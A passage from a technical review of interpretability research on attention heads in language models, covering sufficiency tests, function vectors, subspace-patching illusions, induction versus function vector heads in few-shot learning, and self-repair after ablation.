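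An experimenter could find A and B by testing pairs of heads. Pythia 6.9B has about 524,000 pairs, but larger groups soon become too numerous to test. A model with $n$ heads has $2^n$ possible sets, or about 281 trillion for Pythia 70M, which has only 48 heads.

Finding a sufficient set of heads is not informative in itself, because the set of all heads is sufficient for anything that heads contribute. A sufficient set has to be small to be useful, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one.

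### Searching for a minimal set

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, propose a way to approximate a smallest set without testing them all. They define a minimum sufficient head circuit as the smallest set $H$ with the following property. After removing all of $H$, putting back any $K$ of its heads recovers at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the lost performance:

$$S\big((M \setminus H) \cup H'\big) \;\ge\; S(B) + \varepsilon\,\big(S(M) - S(B)\big) \quad \text{for every } H' \subseteq H \text{ with } |H'| = K$$

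$M$ is the set of all heads in the model, $B$ is a baseline without the candidate heads, and $S$ is the score when only the heads in brackets are active.

The inequality isn't enough by itself. If $K$ is 10, any ten heads satisfy it, because restoring all ten gives the complete model. The definition therefore depends on another property that Chowdhary and colleagues list, that the model does poorly without any of the heads in $H$.

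The inequality also favours redundant heads. For each head in a set of eleven, the group of ten that leaves it out still has to pass, so the set can't contain a necessary head. The method therefore suits OR-like circuits better than AND-like ones.

The search first removes all the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time, to find the quarter of layers that matter most. It then removes all the heads from those layers and tests ten random groups, each half the size of the candidate set, by putting each group back. If the worst group misses the threshold, the search discards all the heads in that group. Otherwise it halves the group size, and it stops when groups of $K$ heads pass. This second stage could discard a head that works only with another head if the two were in different groups.

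Chowdhary and colleagues ran the search 20 times on Gemma-9B for each of three tasks, with $K = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The inputs in each task were correct and incorrect statements. The search selected mainly heads in layers 0 to 6 for grammar, heads in layers 0 to 3 and 11 to 20 for word problems, and heads throughout the network for checking sums. A few heads appeared in almost every run for grammar and for sums, and these differed between the two tasks. But the full sets varied between runs, and Chowdhary and colleagues think several different sets may be able to do the same job.

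Chowdhary and colleagues set a low standard for sufficiency. For sums, the score was 0.99 with all heads and 0.55 without the critical layers. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, a group of ten heads had to reach only about 0.66, when guessing would give 0.5. The score was the accuracy of a separate linear classifier, trained on at most five dimensions of the final layer's representation, rather than the accuracy of the model's own answers. The results therefore show that these heads help keep correct and incorrect statements distinguishable inside the model, but not that they enable it to answer. None of the three tasks tested in-context learning, so the results don't identify a minimal set of heads for few-shot prompts.

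### Adding function vectors to uninformative prompts

Todd and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a small set of heads can be sufficient for few-shot tasks. They took prompts that didn't demonstrate the task, with either no examples or examples with shuffled answers, and added the task's function vector to the residual stream at the last token. They did this about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J.

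Because they used only queries that the model answered correctly with ten good examples, complete recovery would mean an accuracy of 100 percent. The last column below gives the share of the gap that the vector closed:

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 55% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% | 85% |
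| GPT-NeoX | No examples | 6.7% | 57.1% | 54% |
| GPT-NeoX | Shuffled examples | 32.5% | 90.7% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% | 82% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% | 93% |

These figures are averages over six tasks. On 34 other tasks, GPT-J with the vector reached 46.1 percent with no examples and 80.4 percent with shuffled ones, and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2 and 93.0 percent.

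In all three models, the vector closed more of the gap when the prompt had shuffled examples, perhaps because it then had to supply only the relation between question and answer. If sufficiency means closing at least 90 percent of the gap, the vector is sufficient only for Llama 2 70B with shuffled examples.

Choosing the right heads made a large difference. Todd and colleagues also added the average of GPT-J's entire residual stream at one layer, which includes the output of every earlier head and MLP. With no examples in the prompt, this raised accuracy to only 9.5 percent, while the function vector from ten heads raised it to 57.5 percent.

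The vectors also worked in prompts unlike the ones that produced them. Across 20 other layouts with no examples, they raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6.2 to 40.0 percent. Todd and colleagues also added the vector for opposites to ordinary sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a query word in place of x. GPT-J gave the opposite within five tokens 67.7 percent of the time, up from 0.3 percent without the vector. In four other sentences, the success rate rose from under 3 percent to between 46 and 61 percent.

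This experiment adds the vector on top of the heads' existing outputs, whereas a strict restoration test would replace those outputs. It also adds the whole vector at one layer, although the heads are spread across several. The results show that the heads' combined output contains enough information to make the model perform the task, but the model might use that information differently when it arrives from each head separately.

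Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test with shuffled prompts in their own set of models, using 40 tasks and 1,000 new examples per task. They built each function vector from the top 2 percent of heads by function vector score, and built comparison vectors from random heads. In every model except Pythia 2.8B, the function vector recovered most of the accuracy the model had with intact examples.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the heads in Pythia 2.8B may be too small. Each has 80 dimensions, compared with 128 in some models of similar size. They offer this as preliminary evidence that function vectors are stronger where heads are large relative to the model. Pythia 6.9B doesn't fit that explanation well. Its heads are 1.6 times as large as those in Pythia 2.8B, but it has almost 2.5 times as many parameters, so its heads are smaller relative to the model, yet Yin and Steinhardt don't report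 a failure there.

Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy in all 12 models, including Pythia 2.8B. The heads may therefore be necessary but not sufficient in that model, as in an AND circuit. It's also possible that a third of the way through the model was the wrong place to add the vector.

### Restoring a behaviour by an unusual route

A successful restoration shows that an inserted vector can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a case in which an inserted vector produced a behaviour in a way the model normally doesn't.

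They studied subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation from one run to another. In the simplest version, the experimenter picks a direction $v$, a vector of length 1, and changes the activation $a$ only along that direction, so that it matches the activation $a'$ from the other run:

$$a^{\text{patched}} = a + (v \cdot a' - v \cdot a)\,v$$

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first isn't connected to it and the second, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, is always 0.

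Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the first or second unit alone has no effect. Patching the direction that mixes the two equally changes the output to 5, as patching the third unit does. The first unit differs between the runs, and patching the mixed direction transfers that difference to the second unit, which then changes the output. The second unit contributes nothing in ordinary runs, but an experimenter who looked only at outputs would conclude that the mixed direction carries the input through the network.

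Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The task was to name the person who receives an object, as in "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the menu to", where the right answer is "Anna". They used optimisation to search for a direction that encodes which name comes first, then patched along it between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. If the patch works, the model's preference for the right name shrinks or reverses. If the logit difference falls by more than 100 percent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

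| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

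The MLP layer's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later. Most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that lay in those dimensions. Patching the whole layer even increased the model's preference for the right name slightly. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, which suggests that the model does use it.

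Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights can't have learned anything about the order of names, so the success of a patch is poor evidence that a layer normally carries the information. They expect such directions to exist in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that a representation spread over many units will usually overlap with dimensions that the next layer ignores, simply because of the network's geometry. To support this, they apply the same check to the third unit of the copying network, which carries the input to the output, and find that the check would reject even this correct direction. The output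 weights ignore part of it too. Removing that part turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This result depends on the vector's length, which subspace patching requires to be 1. When (0, 0.4, 0.2) is rescaled to length 1, the patching formula gives hidden units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third unit passes the check, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse. The mixed direction also passes, because this network's output depends on only one direction and both patches reduce to it. The copying network therefore can't show whether the check separates real pathways from dormant ones. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the output matrix responds to many directions.

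Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch changed only 4.2 percent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 percent of them right, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that the logit difference is the better measure here, since several components usually contribute to the answer and three shifts of this size would reliably change it. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. Geiger is an author of both that version and the reply.

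Function vectors are less exposed to this problem. Todd and colleagues built them by adding up the average outputs of whole heads when the model does the task, rather than by searching for a direction that would produce the right answers. The changes in accuracy were also large, so the objection about weak effects doesn't apply.

But the function vector could be sufficient without being what the model relies on. If function vector heads and some other set of heads formed an OR circuit, adding the function vector to an empty prompt would make the model perform the task, even if the model could do it equally well without the function vector heads when it had real examples. Testing this requires removing those heads from a run with the examples intact.

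## Induction heads or function vector heads: what removing them shows

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads, which they took as strong evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in small models without MLPs. Three years later, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads from larger models and found that few-shot accuracy hardly fell as long as they kept the heads that also ranked high as function vector heads. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models, measures and ways of removing heads.

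### Single-head ablations in small models

Olsson and colleagues removed heads only from models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer, some with MLPs and some with only attention layers. They ran each model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens with one head's output set to zero, and recorded how the token-loss difference changed. They had no complete set of ablations for their larger models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, so they relied on correlations for those.

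Their main analysis kept the attention weights fixed. They ran the intact model and recorded where every head attended, then ran it again with one head zeroed and made the other heads reuse the recorded weights. The ablation could therefore change what later heads copied but not where they attended. In an induction circuit, a previous-token head helps an induction head attend to the right place, but with recorded weights the induction head attends there even when the previous-token head is zeroed. The method should therefore attribute nearly all of the pair's combined effect to the induction head.

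In the attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads, from when they appeared early in training until the end. Olsson and colleagues were less sure about the models with MLPs. Removing a head from such a model can shift the inputs to an MLP enough to disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. Two heads that feed an MLP may also form an OR circuit, which single-head ablations miss. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head had the opposite effect on the measure, and they couldn't explain why.

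Removing most of the heads that weren't induction heads, one at a time, raised the token-loss difference, as if the damage made the model better at learning from context. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. If an ablation harms the general knowledge, the model can still use the earlier text, but there is little of it near the start. For example, if the loss is 3.2 nats at token 50 and 2.7 at token 500, and removing a head raises these to 3.7 and 2.9, the model predicts worse at both positions, but its token-loss difference grows from 0.5 to 0.8 nats.

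Olsson and colleagues observed heads on few-shot tasks but did not remove any. In a 40-layer model, they found a head that met their definition of an induction head and also seemed to classify word pairs. The prompt listed pairs of words, each followed by a number for one of four categories, so "April lion" had the same number as every other pair of a month and an animal. At the colon before each number, the head gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. Matching by category could help with few-shot tasks, but this observation can't show that the model's answers depended on the head.

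### Few-shot tasks in larger models

Later researchers removed induction heads from much larger models and tested the models on tasks. Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-Context Learning*, studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and reported that performance fell by up to about 32 percent on abstract pattern-recognition tasks. Yin and Steinhardt cite both papers as evidence that removing induction heads considerably lowers few-shot accuracy, and they found the same in their own first experiments.

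They doubt that the induction mechanism was responsible, because heads with high induction scores often have fairly high function vector scores too. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some of the function vector heads.

### Two lists with few heads in common

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They listed the top 2 percent of heads by each score and counted how many appeared on both lists. In seven of the 12 models, the lists had no heads in common. In the other five, 5 to 15 percent of the top induction heads were also top function vector heads. For a model with 1,024 heads, that is one to three of the 20 heads on each list, compared with an average of 0.4 if the lists were unrelated.

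A lack of overlap is weak evidence in models with few heads. Four of the 12 models have 144 heads or fewer, so their lists contain at most three heads each. One shared head would be an overlap of at least a third, so all four must be among the models with no overlap. With lists that short, even the lists for two closely related scores could easily share no heads.

Yin and Steinhardt also ranked the heads on each list by the other score. In most models, the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vector score. Heads chosen at random would average the 50th percentile. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical function vector head would therefore rank between about 51st and 102nd for induction, which is too low for the top 20 but well above most heads.

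The number of heads removed therefore matters. Removing the top 2 percent by induction score leaves most function vector heads in place, but removing the top 10 percent takes out many of them too, so any fall in accuracy could be due to either type of head.

### Removing one type while sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top 1 to 20 percent of heads by induction score and, separately, by function vector score, without accounting for overlap between the two sets. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over their task prompts and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads lowered it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing the two types converged, and the two sets overlapped more.

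They then repeated the experiment using ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2 percent by function vector score and removed the next head on the induction list. When they removed function vector heads, they likewise skipped and replaced any head in the top 2 percent by induction score.

Suppose that removing the four strongest induction heads lowers a model's accuracy from 80 to 65 percent, and that one of the four is also a top function vector head. An experimenter who excludes shared heads keeps that one and removes the fifth-strongest induction head instead. If accuracy now falls only to 79 percent, about the same as after removing four random heads, then the original drop depended almost entirely on removing the shared head.

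Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads with exclusion lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads with exclusion lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, removing either type had similar effects. They conclude that a larger model can do few-shot tasks reasonably well without its induction heads if its top function vector heads remain.

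Excluding shared heads can't show what they contribute. In the example, the head that accounts for the fall in accuracy scores high on both measures, and accuracy might depend on its copying, its task representation or both. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from function-vector-like behaviour. The results are compatible with this, but they would look the same if the shared heads mattered because they did both jobs.

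Yin and Steinhardt consider whether function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. They think the reverse ablation counts strongly against this, because accuracy fell sharply even when they removed only function vector heads without significant induction scores. But those heads were only guaranteed to be outside the top 2 percent for induction. Function vector heads are typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so many of the removed heads probably still showed more induction behaviour than 90 percent of the model's heads. In the seven models without overlap, excluding induction heads doesn't change the top 2 percent of function vector heads. A stricter test would spare, say, the top 10 percent by induction score, but that might leave few function vector heads to remove.

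The weak exclusion rule is less of a problem for the claim about induction heads. It exempts only 20 of the model's 1,024 heads from removal, so removing the top 20 percent by induction score still removes about 200 heads, including many with moderately high function vector scores. If this hurts performance no more than removing random heads, neither induction nor moderate function vector behaviour seems essential for these tasks when the top function vector heads are intact.

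Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work favoured induction heads: it used the token-loss difference, it didn't separate induction heads from function vector heads, and some of it studied only small models. They think the measure matters most. This fits Olsson and colleagues well, but not Bansal and colleagues or Crosbie and Shutova, who tested task performance in models larger than any of the 12 that Yin and Steinhardt studied. For those two papers, the only remaining reason is that they didn't separate the two types of head. Yin and Steinhardt's results alone can't confirm that reason, because they didn't repeat the two papers' ablations on the same models and tasks. Another possible explanation is that copying an earlier item is more useful in Crosbie and Shutova's abstract pattern tasks.

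### Opposite answers from two measures

Yin and Steinhardt got the opposite result when they repeated the ablations with exclusion and measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Removing the same heads from the same model can therefore lead to either conclusion about which type matters more, depending on the measure.

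In models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads or function vector heads did not affect the token-loss difference significantly more than removing random heads did. This is hard to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues, who found large effects in models with only a few layers. Olsson and colleagues got their clearest results from models without MLPs. They also zeroed one head at a time with attention weights fixed, whereas Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads and replaced their outputs with averages. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

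Other evidence suggests that the two measures track different abilities. Olsson and colleagues found that the token-loss difference, the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, was roughly 0.4 nats in almost every model they trained with more than one layer, from two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction removed that part from the score.

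Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found that the two measures can move in opposite directions. As their models trained, few-shot performance improved, but the token-loss difference shrank because predictions improved more for early tokens than for late ones.

Kapl and colleagues also repeated the ablations with exclusion on new models. They compared an ordinary model with a depth-grown model and a looped model, at sizes of about 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. A depth-grown model starts training with four layers and reaches its full depth by duplicating some of its layers several times. A looped model passes the text through the same block of layers more than once. They removed between 1 and 20 percent of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested few-shot performance on 19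 tasks. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one.

As Yin and Steinhardt had found, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did in all three 3B models, while the token-loss difference suffered more from removing induction heads. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore seems to depend on how it was built as well as on its size. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each design at each size, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

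Kapl and colleagues also measured how much each ablation raised the loss at every position, which helps explain why the measures disagree. They removed 9 percent of heads from the 3B models. On early tokens, apart from the first few, removing function vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did. The harm from removing function vector heads then largely levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position. Removing induction heads eventually became more harmful in the grown and looped models, but in the ordinary model, removing function vector heads remained more harmful even for later tokens.

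Subtracting one loss from another hides harm that is about equal at both positions. These invented losses follow the pattern in the ordinary model:

| Run | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.20 | 2.70 | 0.50 |
| Function vector heads removed | 3.60 | 3.12 | 0.48 |
| Induction heads removed | 3.25 | 2.90 | 0.35 |

Removing the induction heads lowers the token-loss difference by 0.15 nats, while removing the function vector heads lowers it by only 0.02. But at token 500, the loss rises by 0.20 nats without the induction heads and by 0.42 without the function vector heads. Function vector heads can therefore matter for predicting ordinary text even if removing them barely changes the token-loss difference, possibly because they help about as much at token 50 as at token 500.

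### Whether the selection method favours function vector heads

The function vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only its attention on random tokens. This difference could well bias the comparison, because the experiment then judges both sets of heads by their effect on few-shot answers. Kapl and colleagues note that the function vector score relies on a causal intervention and not on attention alone, but they don't discuss this possible bias.

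For example, suppose that 20 of a model's 1,000 heads each contribute 2 percentage points to few-shot accuracy, the other 980 contribute nothing, and the contributions add up. A score that measures effects on few-shot answers might place 15 of the important heads in its top 20, and removing those 20 would lower accuracy by 30 points. A score unrelated to few-shot answers would place 0.4 of the important heads in its top 20 on average, so removing its top 20 would lower accuracy by an average of 0.8 points. This gap would appear even if none of the important heads represented the task. The ablation alone would therefore show that the first score is good at finding important heads, but not that those heads matter because they carry function vectors.

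To guard against circularity, Yin and Steinhardt randomly split Todd and colleagues' tasks into 26 for scoring heads and 11 for testing them. They added eight new tasks to the test set, for a total of 19. Removing a head therefore lowers test accuracy only if the head helps with tasks that played no part in its selection. If the same tasks had been used for scoring and testing, the function vector list might have included heads that helped only with particular tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and removing them would have lowered accuracy on those same tasks.

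But the selection and evaluation tasks still have a lot in common. In both, the model sees ten solved pairs and a query, and the result depends on whether it gives the right answer. Any head that is generally useful for such prompts could score well on the selection tasks and matter for the evaluation tasks. Four of the eight new tasks are also variations on tasks in the original set. That set included several kinds of translation and capitalisation, so a random split can put similar tasks on both sides. The other four new tasks test binding, which means tracking which property belongs to which thing in the prompt. They are probably the more demanding test of whether the function vector list generalises.

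There are also reasons to think the bias is limited. The function vector score uses shuffled examples, so it should be low for heads that only respond to the prompt's layout. Heads with high scores could still have been one half of an OR circuit, in which case removing them might have done no harm, so the fall in accuracy is a real finding. The results for the token-loss difference also show that at least some heads with high induction scores are useful.

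The bias therefore affects the comparison more than the finding about function vector heads. Removing those heads lowers few-shot accuracy on tasks that weren't used to select them, however the induction heads are chosen. The claim that the induction mechanism contributes little has less support, because the heads that attend most precisely on random tokens may not be the ones whose copying helps most on real prompts. A fairer comparison would select induction heads by their causal effect too. An experimenter could corrupt the first half of a repeated random sequence, restore one head's output at a time, and rank the heads by how much the repeated token's probability recovers. The experimenter could then remove the top heads from each causal ranking and compare the results. The comparison still wouldn't be fully even, because few-shot prompts are more like the test that selected the function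 vector heads.

The positions at which an experimenter removes a head may also matter. In their few-shot tests, Kapl and colleagues replaced head outputs only at the last token of the prompt and at the tokens generated after it. The function vector score also measures a head's effect at the last token. An induction head that helped earlier in the prompt, perhaps by comparing one solved example with another, would have continued to do so during the few-shot tests. For the token-loss difference, the researchers replaced outputs at every position. Induction heads were therefore removed more thoroughly in the test where they appeared more important, which could explain some of the reversal between the two measures.

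### Induction heads and the set of possible answers

Yang and colleagues offer another account, in which induction heads do matter for few-shot tasks but mainly help the model to recognise the possible labels. Their evidence comes from seven classification datasets with eight solved examples per prompt, mostly tested on Llama-3-8B. They object that a fall in accuracy doesn't reveal what went wrong, so they also recorded the share of answers that were valid labels of any kind, right or wrong:

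$$\text{task-recognition ratio} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i \in \mathbb{Y}\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{Y}$ is the set of labels in the prompt and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer to query $i$. Accuracy cannot exceed this ratio, because every correct answer is a valid label.

The ratio separates two kinds of failure. Suppose a model classifies 100 film reviews as "positive" or "negative":

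| Run | Valid labels | Correct answers | Share of valid labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Model no longer recognises the labels | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Model no longer matches labels to reviews | 90 | 45 | 50% |

In the second run the model usually answers with some unrelated word, but when it does give a label, it chooses as well as before. In the third it nearly always gives a label but is only guessing which one. (These numbers are invented, but the ratios are close to those that Yang and colleagues found.)

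Yang and colleagues removed the top 3 percent of heads by each of their two scores. Removing the task-recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent, and accuracy fell too. Removing the task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 percent but the share of valid labels by only about 10 percent. Removing the top 3 percent of induction heads had an effect very similar to removing the task-recognition heads: the model lost a lot of accuracy, mainly because it stopped answering with valid labels.

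The rankings support this. The top 10 percent of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20 percent mark for task recognition but only at about the 50 percent mark for task learning, which is where randomly chosen heads would rank. Strong induction heads therefore seem no better than average at favouring the correct label over the others.

Yang and colleagues also tested altered prompts. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that the examples no longer showed which label went with which kind of text, removing task-learning heads made little difference, but removing task-recognition heads still greatly hurt performance. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, such as "0" for "negative" and "1" for "positive", removing task-recognition heads had little effect. They attribute this to the change in the relevant set of labels.

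This second result is evidence against the idea that label recognition is mostly copying by induction heads. An induction head should copy "0" and "1" as readily as "negative" and "positive", so removing it should hurt performance with either pair of labels. Many of the task-recognition heads must therefore respond to what the original labels mean. Their overlap with induction heads is well above chance but only partial, so some could copy labels while others respond to meaning.

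Yin and Steinhardt found no overlap between induction heads and function vector heads in seven models and 5 to 15 percent overlap in the other five, and concluded that the two types are mostly distinct. Yang and colleagues nevertheless support their account by citing them for the finding that the two types "overlap strongly". They presumably had in mind the correlation that Yin and Steinhardt found between induction scores and function vector scores. Even with that correlation, function vector heads fit the task-recognition role poorly, because the function vector score tends to miss heads that only identify the set of labels.

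The two accounts may be compatible. Yang and colleagues' main experiment removed induction heads without sparing function vector heads, like Yin and Steinhardt's first round of ablations, which also lowered accuracy. The tasks also differ. Copying an earlier label in a sentiment task always gives a valid answer, and is right about half the time if two labels are equally common, whereas copying an earlier answer in the prompt about opposites is always wrong. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translation, are like the opposites prompt, so an average over 19 tasks could hide a larger effect on the few classification tasks. Removing induction heads on Yang and colleagues' datasets while sparing function vector heads, and recording how often the model answers with a valid label, would show whether copying contributes to label recognition separately from function vector heads.

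## When other parts of the model make up for a removed head

In Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, removing induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. The induction heads may still have contributed to accuracy in the intact model, because a model that has lost some heads may reach the same answer in a different way.

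Two things can hide the contribution of a working head. Other heads may already have been doing the same work in parallel, so that enough of it continues without the removed head. Or later components may change what they add once the head's output is missing. This second process is called self-repair. The invented figures below show how far "small" leads "large" on the opposites prompt, in nats, in one model of each kind:

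| Source of the lead | Parallel heads: intact | Parallel heads: A removed | Self-repair: intact | Self-repair: A removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Head B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total lead | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Both models still answer "small", so their accuracy doesn't change. With parallel heads, the lead falls by the full 1.0 that head A supplied, which an experimenter who records logits will notice. With self-repair, the lead falls by only 0.3, so head A looks unimportant even to an experimenter who records logits.

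### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first well-documented case came from the task that Makelov and colleagues later used, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the menu to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced which heads produce the answer, "Anna". The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3 percent of prompts, and the average difference in log probability is 3.56 nats. Three heads in the later layers, which they called name mover heads, seemed to be mostly responsible for the final step, attending to "Anna" and copying it to the end of the sentence.

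Wang and colleagues then removed all three heads at once. They replaced each one's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, which should erase any information about the right name. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

When they searched the damaged model for heads that directly affected the answer, they found new ones and called the eight strongest "backup name mover heads". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the name of the person giving the object. Some of the backups had therefore probably been working in parallel with the name movers before the removal.

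Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how other heads compensated. In their version of the experiment, removing the three name movers reduced the lead from 2.57 to 2.29 nats, a drop of 11 percent, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 nats. To check whether this rise was keeping the answer correct, they removed the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact run. The lead fell by about another 0.6 nats. That is only a little over half of the 1.11 nats the backups had added, perhaps because further components respond when the backups cannot.

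### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that whole layers can compensate for one another in a much larger model. They gave 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a particular athlete plays, to a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced an entire attention layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, and calculated how much every other layer then added directly to the logit of the model's original top answer.

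McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because the damage from removing a layer should spread to later layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add considerably more to the answer, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

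Late MLP layers also contributed. They tend to lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, but they lowered it less after the ablation. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where these changes together restored about 70 percent of the logit lost by ablating a layer. Removing a middle layer with a direct effect of 1 nat would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3 nats.

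McGrath and colleagues also point out that a large direct effect and a small total effect don't always mean self-repair. If a later layer always subtracts exactly what an earlier one adds, removing the earlier layer doesn't change the output, because the later layer was already cancelling its contribution before it got there. In true self-repair, the contribution did reach the output, and another part of the model replaced it after the removal.

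### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the gap between direct and total effects into a definition:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Removing this contribution should lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else changes. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60 percent of the loss.

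Rushing and Nanda looked for this effect in single heads on ordinary text, instead of in whole layers or on one narrow task. In Pythia-1B, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and averaged the results over a million tokens. Other parts of the model partly made up for the loss of many heads, especially heads in later layers. They found the same in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama 7B.

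Self-repair varies widely from token to token, which the averages hide. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, in which case removing the head raised the correct answer's logit. The self-repair measure was sometimes negative for a helpful head, meaning that later components did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage. For one head in Pythia-410M, the size of the head's direct contribution to a token had no clear relation to how much the logit fell without the head.

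Experimenters therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that the model makes up for a fixed share of the lost effect, such as 70 percent. They would have to measure the share for the specific head and prompts. Rushing and Nanda are still fairly optimistic about using ablation to find important heads. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even after partial repair. The ranking of moderately important heads is less reliable, because it may depend on how much the model makes up for each one's removal.

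### Repair by the final normalisation

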